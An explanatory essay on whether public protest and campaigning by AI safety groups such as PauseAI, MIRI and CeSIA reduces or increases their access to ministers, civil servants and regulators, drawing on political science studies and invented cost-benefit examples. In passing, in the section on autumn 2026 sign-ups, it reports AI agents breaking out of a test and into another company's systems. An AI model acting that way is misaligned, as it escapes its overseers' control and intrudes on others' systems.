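# Does public campaigning cost AI safety groups their access to regulators?

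## What counts as access, and who seeks it on AI safety

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some of its organisations write policy papers and brief officials in private, some march and collect signatures, and others do both. People in the field disagree about whether the public work damages the private work. A minister who sees a group protesting outside the department might stop inviting it in, or might decide to find out what it wants. Political scientists have long studied how campaigning relates to access among farming, business and environmental groups. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI safety groups, so any answer has to rely on evidence from other fields and on these groups' own short record.

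A group has access when the people who make or apply policy hear from it directly, whether in a meeting, at a hearing, on an advisory committee, or in a consultation to which they invited it. Much of what groups count as engagement with government falls short of that. *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) distinguishes access, which officials grant and can withhold, from involvement, which is up to the group. Anyone can answer an online consultation or send written evidence to a committee, and a group with more staff can do more of it. A campaigner who emails every member of parliament is involved, and gains access if one member then invites them in for half an hour. The paper adds a third concept, prominence, for groups that officials treat as the voice of a whole constituency, as when British ministers use "the farm lobby" and "the National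 Farmers' Union" interchangeably. A group can win a meeting quickly, but prominence takes years and depends mostly on how officials see the group.

Influence, unlike access, is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the group. Weiler, Eichenberger and colleagues (2018), in *More equal than others*, treat access as necessary for influence in most cases but never sufficient, since an official can listen and do nothing. Some groups may also have influence without access. In *Pressure Groups* (2005), Wyn Grant, a political scientist at the University of Warwick, explored the argument that groups outside government's circle can still set the political agenda, using campaigns over obesity and over divorced fathers' contact with their children. A group might therefore lose its meetings with officials and still get its policy, or keep them all and get nothing, so evidence about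 either access or influence cannot replace evidence about the other.

### Whose door, and how to tell whether it opened

"Government" also covers several bodies with different powers. Legislators vote on bills and question ministers. Ministers decide what to propose, and civil servants draft it, usually before anyone outside has seen a text. Regulators make or enforce binding rules. Testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluate AI models and advise, but cannot stop a company from releasing one. A group may have good access to one of these bodies and little to another. Weiler and colleagues describe research on Denmark in which business and labour groups were better than citizen groups at getting seats on administrative committees, while citizen groups had more access than business associations to parliamentary committees. The usual explanation is that unelected officials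 want technical expertise and elected ones care more about public opinion and legitimacy. Where parliament mostly amends what the administration has already written, access to legislators is also much less useful than access to the civil servants who write the draft.

Researchers can observe access in several ways, all of them partial. Some governments publish records of ministerial meetings, which list the outside organisations that met ministers, the date and a few words on the subject. A great advantage of these records is that the groups did not write them. But they usually leave out conversations with the mid-level officials who draft policy, as well as meeting requests that ministers turned down. If a group has no recorded meetings, researchers therefore can't tell from the records whether it asked without success or never asked.

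Seats on advisory committees are just as easy to verify, and an official has to grant them. But a seat lasts for years, so it is slow to reflect what the group does in the meantime, and an official may grant it as a courtesy. Invitations to testify have a similar weakness, because a committee may call a witness for balance or publicity. They also need to be counted separately from written evidence, which a group can submit uninvited. Weiler and colleagues describe a Danish team that counted letters to parliamentary committees as access only if a member followed up, for instance by putting a question to a minister.

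The remaining method is to ask the groups. Surveys can pick up phone calls, refusals and private conversations that no register covers. But they depend on honest and accurate answers, and Weiler and colleagues prefer observed data partly because groups may misreport their activities and success. Campaigns that depend on donations have an obvious reason to report any access they gain. Belli and Beyers, in *Access. A Note on Operationalization and Measurements*, treat self-reported access and traces in public documents as distinct approaches. A finding about campaigning that appears only in self-reports deserves less confidence than one that appears in both.

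How much access a group gets matters, as well as whether it gets any. Weiler and colleagues compared the interest groups that existed in Switzerland in 2010 with those present in the administration and in parliament in 2010 and 2011. They used hurdle models, which analyse whether a group gets any access separately from how much it gets. Officials were no more likely to let in business associations and trade unions than citizen groups, but among the groups they let in, they gave the economic ones more access. Something similar could happen to campaigners. If officials grant every group one meeting but reserve further meetings for groups that don't protest, a count of which groups had ever had a meeting would show no penalty.

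### Insiders, outsiders and groups that are both

Political scientists distinguish inside lobbying, which is direct and mostly private contact such as briefings, memos and technical comments, from outside lobbying, which is pressure through the public, such as protests, petitions, advertising, open letters and media campaigns. In Britain, groups themselves are also classed as insiders or outsiders according to their standing with officials, so the two kinds of lobbying need not match the two kinds of group. In a 1978 working paper, Grant defined insider groups as those that officials regard as legitimate and consult regularly, and outsider groups as those that lack that standing because they cannot get it or do not want it. In *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, Marsh, Toke and colleagues (2009) credit Grant with the original distinction.

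That last clause combines how officials see a group ("cannot get it") with a choice the group made ("do not want it"). Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, objected that the terms "insider" and "outsider" conflate strategy with status, and proposed amendments to separate the two. Grant accepted in *Pressure Politics* (2004) that changes in British politics had exposed the distinction to new criticism, but he still thought it worth keeping because people in politics still understand their position partly in terms of inclusion and exclusion. He also noticed established insiders changing their strategies, and a year later pointed to growing cooperation between the National Farmers' Union, one of the most established insider groups in Britain, and Farmers for Action, a direct-action group.

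Defining an outsider as a group that protests and has no access assumes in advance that groups that campaign lose access. Tactics and access have to be recorded separately, and Saunders, Nadel and Walley (2025) show one way to do this in *It's Not Just Structural*. They surveyed environmental organisations in London in 2023 and 2024, and 66 of the 279 they approached completed the whole questionnaire. For status, they asked about the organisation's relationship with government, on a scale from "frequently seeks our organisation's advice" to unsuccessful or blacklisted, with a separate category for groups that had no relationship. For tactics, they sorted groups into insiders, which work as government consultees and may also work with the media; outsiders, which do no consultee work and use boycotts, blockades or other civil disobedience; and "thresholders", which combine consultee work with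 public activity such as petitions, marches or litigation.

Saunders and colleagues counted 3 insiders, 15 outsiders and 47 thresholders, which fall between the two. This middle category is broad enough to include education and practical conservation work, so most of the 47 may not be protesters in the ordinary sense. Groups with more moderate tactics tended to have closer relations with government. This pattern is equally consistent with campaigning reducing access and with a lack of access leading groups to campaign. Saunders and colleagues themselves think that tactics and opportunities shape each other.

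Their counts also show that involvement differs from access. Thirty-one groups reported no relationship with national government and three reported a bad one, yet only 15 qualified as outsiders. By their definitions, at least 19 groups were therefore doing some kind of consultee work without a good relationship with national government. Some may deal only with local councils, and others may only answer consultations open to everybody.

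AI safety also has mixed cases, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is hard to place under either of Grant's headings. For most of its history, the Californian organisation focused on research and regarded persuading the wider public as a distraction. In February 2026 its president, Nate Soares, and its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices. In March Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports both events. Because the meeting came before the protest, these events don't show whether the protest affected MIRI's access.

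### The groups, and their turn to the public

Sorting the groups by what they do is more useful. Many people in the field produce analysis for a small audience, working at think tanks and policy research bodies or inside government and the AI companies. Other organisations both brief lawmakers and run public campaigns. The clearest example is ControlAI, a British non-profit.

The protest groups differ from one another more than outsiders tend to assume. PauseAI began in 2023, when, according to the Indian science magazine Shaastra, the Utrecht-based engineer Joep Meindertsma started coordinating online with people who wanted an international pause on the most powerful systems. It forbids its members to do anything illegal, and it writes to and meets lawmakers as well as demonstrating. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion formed Pull the Plug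 in Britain around the turn of 2026. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops and, according to its partner in a joint march, concentrates on harm from current products (PauseAI, 2026). It also favours direct action. A newspaper feature carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva in October 2026 put its membership at about 300 and described some members going into a hotel to disrupt a technology industry dinner. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the reporter that tactics such as gluing oneself to roads were "extremely counterproductive". Stop AI, in San Francisco, opposes superintelligence. According to UnHerd, one of its founders spent 30 days on hunger strike against the AI companies.

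None of this existed when the field took shape. For years its members relied on what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", because publicity might set off the race they feared and the people who mattered were few and reachable. Transformer credits insiders with a part in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the staffing of the UK's institute, and the testing and transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, the EU moved to dilute and delay its Act, and in August 2025 a network of pro-AI political funds launched with more than $100 million. People who had counted on quiet persuasion began to feel the lack of a public constituency. Others in the field still think turning to the public is a mistake. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argues that the field's main assets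 are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

The turn to public campaigning began in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Street protests followed but were much smaller. An announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, listed seven locations in six countries for 21 October 2023. PauseAI claimed protests in 14 cities the following May, but ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) put the London contingent, outside the government's technology department, at about 20. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people.

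On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant recalled "thousands". The lower numbers are more credible, since even the organisers claimed only 500. Three or four weeks later, the San Francisco protest where Soares spoke drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

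Interest rose sharply that autumn. Weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached 681 in the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, according to figures in Formosa Deportiva. On Saturday 21 November 2026 PauseAI's British branch marched from near the BBC to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak both put the crowd at "hundreds". The two Turkish outlets describe the February march in almost the same words and probably share a source, so I count theirs as one estimate, which is too loose to show whether the November crowd was bigger than February's. The destination had clearly changed, from the companies in February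 to the prime minister, whose government the marchers want to be heard by.

If PauseAI has more meetings with ministers in the months after that march, the march may not be the cause, because the same news that filled its volunteer lists would have made officials readier to talk to almost anyone about AI risk. If PauseAI gets fewer meetings than a think tank, campaigning may not be the cause either. PauseAI has different staff and expertise, and it asks for a halt to frontier development, which a government might decline to discuss even with a group that never protested. It may also have started protesting because officials were already not listening. Comparing campaigners with non-campaigners, or one group before and after a protest, shows the effect of campaigning only to the extent that the comparison rules out these other explanations. For each piece of evidence, the question is whether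 the same group, at the same time and with the same demands, would have had more or less access to a given set of officials if it had not campaigned.

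## Why officials may shut out groups that campaign

Political scientists usually explain access as a trade. Officials are short of time and lack some of what their jobs require, which outside groups can supply in exchange for being heard. Exchange theory, which political scientists borrowed from 1960s sociology, treats a meeting as one transaction in a voluntary relationship that lasts only as long as both sides benefit. An official may therefore stop inviting a group because it has become less useful or harder to deal with, rather than to punish it.

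### What each side brings to the trade

Much of what officials want is information. In *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, Bouwen (2002) examines the financial industry's lobbying in Brussels. He calls the information that companies and trade associations exchange for meetings "access goods", and argues that each institution gives most access to whoever can best supply the kind it needs most. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws with a small staff, so it mainly needs technical expertise. By the time a draft reaches the European Parliament, the technical work is mostly done, and members want to know how the law would affect a whole industry across Europe and the voters in their own countries. Officials also value speed, and a company can answer a technical question faster than a European federation, which has to consult national associations,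 which consult their own members.

Bouwen wrote about business, but the same reasoning applies to AI safety groups. A civil servant writing rules on the testing of AI models needs to know whether a proposed test would work and what it would cost. The official has little reason to meet volunteers who can't answer those questions, whether or not they march.

Officials also want legitimacy, meaning that other people accept a policy as justified, and campaigning groups can help with this. Albareda, Saz-Carranza and colleagues (2022), in *Lobbying the executive branch*, distinguish output legitimacy, which comes from a policy working well, from input legitimacy, which comes from giving everyone with a stake a chance to speak. Companies mostly help with output legitimacy, through their technical knowledge. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) help more with input legitimacy because they claim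 to speak for the public. They can also often tell a minister who will support a proposal and who will fight it.

Campaigning can still lead officials to shut a group out, most obviously by making it look indiscreet. An official who wants comments on an unpublished draft has to trust the group not to leak it, but a group that depends on public attention always has a reason to. The official can't know in advance whether the group would keep the draft private.

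Public commitments also make a group less flexible. If a group has told its supporters that only a ban on superintelligence is enough, it may struggle to help an official who wants to know which of two versions of a reporting rule is better. It may reply that neither is enough, or fear that its supporters will call it a sell-out if it endorses one. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote in 1968 that few people can be convincing as advocate and arbiter at the same time. He also noted that protest leaders have a stronger bargaining position when they can guarantee how their followers will behave. A loose network of volunteers often cannot offer that guarantee.

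Hostility can also keep a group out. Lipsky observed that people in power do not like to sit down with rogues. A minister whom the group attacks in public may expect it to use anything said in a meeting in its campaign. Civil servants who could use the group's expertise may avoid it to spare the minister embarrassment, and both may worry that a meeting would look like a reward for protesting. How much this matters depends on what the official wants from the group. Maloney and colleagues distinguish consultation from bargaining and negotiation. Sending a hostile group a public document carries little risk, but bargaining with it over an unfinished text takes a lot of trust. Campaigners might therefore stay on the consultation list but be left out of the bargaining, which matters more.

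### A worked example

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that an official agrees to a meeting only if

information + legitimacy > time cost + (chance of public embarrassment × damage from it)

Suppose an official values a group's information at 3 and the legitimacy the group brings at 2. Against that, the official values the time a meeting takes at 2 and avoiding public embarrassment at 10. If p is the chance of embarrassment, the official will meet the group only if 3 + 2 > 2 + 10p, so p must be below 0.3.

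If the group starts with a p of 0.05 and a noisy petition raises it to 0.25, the group keeps its access. If a blockade then raises p to 0.35, the expected cost rises to 5.5, above the benefit of 5, and the official declines. A group could therefore campaign for years without losing any access and then lose all access to this official. A study of many groups might also find almost no average effect on access, even though a few groups near the limit had lost all of theirs.

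The limit differs between groups and between officials. If the group's expertise were worth 5 instead of 3, the limit would rise to 0.5. If the official were more exposed, with the harm from embarrassment set at 20, the limit for the original group would fall to 0.15. A campaign can also raise the legitimacy term by showing that many people care, and an official who turns away a popular group may find the refusal embarrassing too. The formula therefore doesn't show whether campaigning reduces access overall.

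### Who meets whom in the European Commission

Albareda and colleagues tested exchange theory using records of meetings with outside organisations, which senior Commission officials have had to publish since 2014. For each of the 3,359 business groups and NGOs that had at least one such meeting between November 2014 and February 2021, they noted which of three kinds of official it had met. Political heads are the Commission's president, vice-presidents and commissioners, who roughly correspond to ministers. Political advisers work in a commissioner's private office. Top civil servants, called directors general, run the permanent departments that prepare the laws.

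The team expected directors general to favour business, because these officials need technical knowledge and work out of public view. They expected political heads, whom the press watches, to favour NGOs, and advisers to treat the two alike. To test this, they used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They held constant each group's resources, the range of its policy interests, its years on the EU's lobbying register, and whether it had European interests, a Brussels headquarters or a place in a Commission expert group. The table gives the estimated probability that a group had met each kind of official.

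| Kind of official | NGOs | Business groups |
|---|---|---|
| Top civil servants | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| Political advisers | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| Political heads | 55.4% | 55.8% |

Only the prediction about civil servants held. Business groups also had a smaller advantage with advisers, and commissioners showed no detectable preference. Albareda and colleagues suggest that commissioners may keep up a neutral appearance while their advisers meet business groups behind the scenes. If so, an NGO that judged its standing by its meetings with commissioners would overestimate it.

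The study provides little direct evidence about campaigning because the team did not record groups' tactics. NGOs rely more on public pressure than companies do, but they also tend to have less technical expertise, and they may ask to see commissioners because meeting a well-known politician impresses their members. The team acknowledge that they cannot separate officials' willingness to grant meetings from groups' efforts to seek them. Their main sample also leaves out any group that never got a meeting. When they looked at all 10,243 groups on the register, business had the advantage with all three kinds of official. Commissioners do not stand for re-election, so elected ministers may react differently to public pressure.

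The gap between commissioners and civil servants still matters when checking whether campaigning reduces a group's access. A minister has more to lose from embarrassment than a civil servant, but also more to gain from being seen to listen. If the gain outweighs the risk, a campaigning group might keep its meetings with ministers after civil servants had stopped answering its emails, and records of ministerial meetings would not show that loss of access.

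### An insider's account from Paris

A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, has described how this trade works in AI policy. He started out in public advocacy and now spends much of his time on ministers' private offices in Paris and on international forums. He still does public work, and initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for limits on AI. But he estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, mostly private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

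He describes three ways to conduct a meeting. A visitor using the "bazooka" delivers urgent talking points without finding out what the official needs, usually assuming there won't be another chance. The "useful assistant" listens, works out what the official is dealing with that month and helps with it, perhaps by sending a short note or making an introduction, even if the subject is not the group's own. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the group's real concern. By then the assistant has become an "advisor", whose warnings the official is ready to hear.

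The useful assistant helps officials before asking them for anything, and also lowers their risk of embarrassment. A typical memo might tell an adviser that a measure is politically safe because another official document already uses the same framing. For the same purpose, CeSIA cites a poll in which French respondents favoured red lines for AI by nine to one. An insider can also propose measures that officials would accept but have not yet considered, he says. His example is the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which AI companies publicly answer a list of questions about their practices. CeSIA worked on the list and made sure it included questions about whistleblower protection and about the point at which severe risks become unreasonable.

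His case against the bazooka depends on how many officials matter. He thinks perhaps three or four people in the French executive matter for AI, and that they all know one another. A visitor who offends one of four loses a quarter of the available access, and possibly all of it once they talk, while a campaigner who annoys one of the 650 members of the House of Commons can still approach the rest. He therefore thinks ControlAI's programme of briefing members of parliament makes sense in Britain, where ministers come from parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. In France he would rather brief the two or three decision-makers around the president and ministers. If he is right, the same tactic could greatly reduce a group's access in one country and barely affect it in another.

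But the bazooka metaphor describes how someone behaves in a meeting with officials, where the risk is not being invited back, rather than public protest. A group could behave this way without ever campaigning in public, or could hold protest marches and still be attentive in meetings. The co-founder admits that his contrast between insiders and outsiders combines several distinctions, including visible versus invisible work and executive versus legislature.

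The evidence is also thin. He says he has found by experience that the bazooka can burn a relationship and that helpfulness builds on itself, but he gives no count of meetings or refusals and no case of an official shutting out a group because it campaigned. Those claims, the figure of three or four people and his guess that 90% of policy work in administrations is largely invisible all rest on one practitioner's experience, mostly in France. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, he discloses that he runs a think tank that does this kind of work and tells readers to "discount accordingly". Someone who works closely with the same French circles doubted that CeSIA's actions had produced the successes he partly credited to it. He replied that several of its contributions can be publicly checked, or soon will be, and conceded that CeSIA had been absent from most of the rooms where the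 larger decisions he listed were made.

### What it costs to stay welcome

The same critic raised a more general problem: outsiders cannot correct work done in private. A poor open letter attracts critics, but a poor memo to a minister's adviser does not, so the group that wrote it may never learn that it failed. Where only a few officials matter, the memo may also have made them less willing to hear from other groups. The small number of officials is therefore as much a reason to worry about bad private advice, however politely it is given, as to be cautious about aggressive campaigning.

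Another drawback is co-optation, in which a group softens its demands or criticism to keep its access. This can happen without bad faith. Someone who is welcome partly because they cause no trouble has a reason, at every meeting, to put off the awkward subject until the next one. The CeSIA co-founder accepts that an adviser who never explains the risks becomes a sycophant. Yet one of his main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable. A rising count might therefore reflect officials' influence on the group.

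Research on trade unions and employers' associations describes a similar drift. Their leaders have something to offer a government only if they are willing to compromise, and years of close involvement in policy tend to distance them from their members. Government funding can add to the pressure, since it usually comes with conditions.

A co-opted group would get many meetings with officials. By saying less, it has almost no chance of embarrassing an official, who keeps inviting it as long as what it still says is useful. A campaigning group might have fewer meetings but say more in each, so comparing the two by number of meetings would make campaigning look worse than it was. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI safety groups hold back in private.

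Private access can also disappear when the people who granted it leave. The co-founder concedes that access to the executive depends on who is in office and will most likely end on election day, whereas public support and contacts across a legislature take longer to build but survive a hostile government better. Political advisers are the least secure contacts, because politicians appoint them personally and only temporarily. Career civil servants stay longer, but they were also the Commission officials with whom NGOs did worst relative to business. A group that gives up campaigning to keep a minister's adviser as a contact may lose that contact within a year or two anyway.

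### Whether officials mind blunt warnings

All this assumes that alarming messages put officials off. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Nate Soares argues that people in AI policy misjudge their listeners. He says that if they talk about extinction as though it were shameful to believe in, officials pick up the shame and treat the idea accordingly. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

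Soares also points to the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his then-forthcoming book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some of them had praised the book in private, but no member of Congress who had done so would yet endorse it publicly.

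Soares takes this as a sign that people are ready to hear about the danger. It also fits exchange theory rather well, because these politicians would listen to an extreme warning in private but avoided any public association with it. A group might therefore lose nothing by being blunt in a meeting, but be refused another if it announced that the politician agreed.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Soares acknowledges that he cannot share the details of many of these conversations, and that other people have told him politicians may just be saying what they think their supporters want to hear. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, argues against "safe-seeming messaging" and cites politicians' statements about superintelligence in the summer of 2025 as a sign that plain speaking was working. But one commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *A case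 for courage when speaking of AI danger*, attributes the change of mood in Washington almost entirely to AI systems getting better. If that is right, officials would have become more receptive however the groups had talked.

Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a Californian bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped to write it, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, and because he thought annual reports were a strange response to something that might kill everyone. He grants that the veto fits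 both readings. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he said this could be hindsight. The dispute is mostly about influence, and neither side claims that the drafters gained or lost meetings because of how they spoke.

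Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He complains that they used language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He believes this made a backlash inevitable and polarised the issue of AI risk. If he is right, quieter groups were harmed too. But the timing alone can't establish the cause, because a new American administration and well-funded pro-AI political groups arrived in the same period. Amodei also runs one of the companies that the campaigners want to stop.

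Soares and the CeSIA co-founder agree on more than their slogans suggest. Soares uses "courage" to refer to what people say, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. The co-founder accepts that an insider must eventually explain the full danger. They disagree about whether to do so at the first meeting or after months of smaller favours, and about whether modest requests such as mandatory incident reporting are worth making in the meantime. Waiting carries little risk with an official who will be in post for ten years, but a minister may be gone by next summer, before the meeting at which the group had planned to be frank.

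## Why officials may open the door to groups that campaign

In the exchange described so far, an official who declines a meeting saves an hour, avoids a possible embarrassment and faces no consequences. That may be realistic when few people have heard of the group. After a successful campaign, though, a refusal can become a news story or a grievance that voters remember.

Campaigns can change an official's calculation before that point by drawing attention to the subject. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention parliament and government later gave an issue, with the media as an intermediary. A politician who expects questions about AI has a reason to talk to someone who understands it.

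Politicians also learn about voters from a campaign. Pollsters rarely ask about narrow policy questions, so a politician may not know whether anyone minds how the government regulates AI. One PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalls a politician's aide claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. If several hundred people march on a Saturday, many others probably share their concern. Politicians know that campaigners have a reason to exaggerate their support, but a rough idea of what voters think can be more useful than no information.

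A campaign can also make one group the obvious one for officials to contact, which is close to what Halpin and Fraussen mean by prominence. Officials who want to know what protesters would settle for need someone who can speak for them. Leaders of the American civil rights movement, for example, could tell politicians which concessions would end the protests. PauseAI's German branch has assigned a lobbyist to be its contact for policymakers.

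This last step can easily fail, because a campaign may draw attention to the issue and not to the group. A minister who notices a march about AI might phone a professor instead of the organizers. One sympathetic critic of PauseAI noticed that the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar statement from PauseAI. A campaign could therefore improve access for other people who work on AI safety but not for the campaigners.

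### Adding the cost of refusing

The official in the earlier invented example agreed to a meeting only if the chance of embarrassment, p, was below 0.3. Suppose that the group has since run a popular campaign, and that turning it away would now cost the official 3, because the local newspaper would report it. Avoiding that cost is a further reason to say yes, so the official agrees if

information + legitimacy + cost of refusing > time cost + (chance of public embarrassment × damage from it)

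With the same numbers as before, this gives 3 + 2 + 3 > 2 + 10p, so p must be below 0.6. The official now tolerates twice the risk, and the blockade that raised p to 0.35 would no longer lose the group its meeting.

For each extra point of harm that refusing a meeting would do to an official, the official can accept a 0.1 higher chance of embarrassment (p). Campaigners gain access only if they raise the harm from refusing by enough to make up for the chance of embarrassment. A large, dull petition might raise that harm by 3 points and hardly affect p. If a stunt attracted the same attention but raised p to 0.7, the group would still not get the meeting.

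Refusing also harms some officials more than others. Voters can remove a member of parliament but not a civil servant, whose name they probably don't know. If refusing does the civil servant no harm, the limit stays at 0.3.

Meetings granted under pressure may also be less useful. An official who agrees only because refusing would look bad might offer just twenty minutes and a photograph. A register of ministerial meetings would list that in the same way as a serious discussion. Once newspapers lose interest, the official can again refuse without looking bad, so a group that has had nothing useful to tell them by then may not get a second meeting.

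### How protests affect what politicians think

Experiments can partly answer whether real politicians respond to these signals. In the spring of 2015, Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, recruited 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of parliament and 12 ministers. They recruited 65% of those they approached, a high rate for such busy people. Each politician watched two fictional television news reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure.

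The demand was the same in every report, but the researchers randomly varied the protest. The main features they varied came from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that protesters impress people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. After each report, the politicians answered questions on 0-to-10 scales about how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it and whether they would act on it. The table gives the estimated change in points.

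| Change to the protest | Importance of the issue | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 people instead of about 500 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| One shared message instead of several | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Calm instead of broken windows and arrests | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| Further protest planned instead of none | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

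These effects are modest. A protest with all four desirable features scored 5.3 on intention to act, against 4.2 for a protest with none of them. Politicians' existing views mattered far more. The predicted score was 9.5 for the kind of politician most sympathetic to asylum seekers and 2.2 for the least sympathetic kind. But Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the features of a protest worked only on politicians who already agreed. They also expect protests about newer issues to have more effect, because politicians already had settled opinions about asylum. Many politicians probably have less settled opinions about AI.

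The experiment did not measure access. "Acting" meant taking a public stance or doing something formal such as asking a parliamentary question, and none of the questions was about meeting the demonstrators. The politicians also reported only what they intended to do. Every report showed a protest, so the results compare one kind of protest with another and can't show whether protesters would have done better by writing a letter. The reports on the large protest also described the turnout as higher than expected, and those on the small one as lower, so some of the estimated effect of numbers may have come from surprise.

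Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, did ask about meetings. The experiment had 1,003 local politicians imagine a protest about housing in their own municipality. When the protest had 500 people instead of 10, they were more likely to say they would take up the issue within their party, but not significantly more likely to say they would offer the protesters a meeting. A large protest about AI might therefore get politicians to discuss the issue among themselves without getting the organisers a meeting.

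### Pressure on regulators

Regulators are harder to influence than politicians. In the United States, agencies usually publish draft rules and let anybody comment on them, so researchers can study campaigns on a very large scale. For *Public Pressure*, one of two linked pieces of work, the political scientist Judge-Lord collected millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 and traced them to the campaigns behind them, using text-matching methods like those that detect plagiarism. Just 100 organisations, most of them public interest groups, had mobilised more than 80% of the comments. Business interests rarely ran campaigns that faked popular support, and when they did, it was nearly always in response to a big public interest campaign.

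An agency has to accept the comments people send, so sending one is involvement rather than access. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* examines whether comments influence what the agency does next. An earlier study of 22 environmental rules found that the agency cited detailed technical comments more often than form letters. Judge-Lord objects that this compares the work of an organisation's lawyers with that of its digital campaigners, when both are helping the same lobbying effort. *Policy Influence* therefore studies whole coalitions. Judge-Lord hand-coded a random sample of rules for whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted, then compared coalitions that had mobilised the public with those that had not.

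There was little evidence that public pressure directly made a coalition more successful. Pressure did seem to work on legislators, since members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups campaigned about it. Coalitions with more members of Congress behind them also did better. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

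Groups also choose when to campaign, and Judge-Lord warns that this choice may depend on how well they expect to do. If they go to the public mainly when they think they are losing, a campaign that rescued some of their proposals could appear to have achieved nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence that campaigns fail, though it doesn't support the idea that regulators give in to them.

Regulators have good reasons to be less responsive to public pressure than ministers are. A minister can admit to changing a policy because 50,000 people wrote in. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, told campaigners that the number of letters on each side might indicate public interest, but that it was legally required to base its decision on the facts and the law. A regulator that justified a rule by counting letters would give the affected companies an argument to use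 in court. Another reason is that the people who write rules, like other unelected officials, mainly want technical expertise.

Public support can still be useful to a regulator. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that when a public movement leads to a new agency to control an industry, the movement may lose interest and leave the agency to face the industry alone. A new AI regulator in that position might welcome campaigners who defended its budget, even if it could never cite them as a reason for a rule. It might also meet them because of that support, but neither of Judge-Lord's studies measured meetings.

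### The argument as AI campaigners make it

PauseAI's leaders made the case for public pressure while raising funds in mid-2026. They imagined a Member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on the dangers of AI and more or less believes it, but does nothing because acting would mean fighting a fast-growing industry and none of her constituents has mentioned the subject. The leaders argued that she would have acted on the same briefing if constituents had been writing to her for six months.

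PauseAI says it ran into this problem at a conference it held in the European Parliament in February 2026. In one account, a member of the Parliament said she agreed with the group but could not act without public support. In another, PauseAI names her as Saskia Bricmont and says she agreed and asked for more public support. The second statement is much weaker, and a politician could make it to almost any visitor. PauseAI was asking donors to fund efforts to build public support, so it had a reason to favour the stronger version.

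Either way, Bricmont had already listened to PauseAI. By its own account, the group had access but lacked influence, which it hoped to gain from a larger public following. The imagined politician has also already agreed to the briefing. PauseAI's story is therefore little evidence of whether campaigning gets a group access to officials. One of its leaders later conceded to a critic that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, since a government had banned an AI model without any, but added that another political leader could undo such a decision just as quickly.

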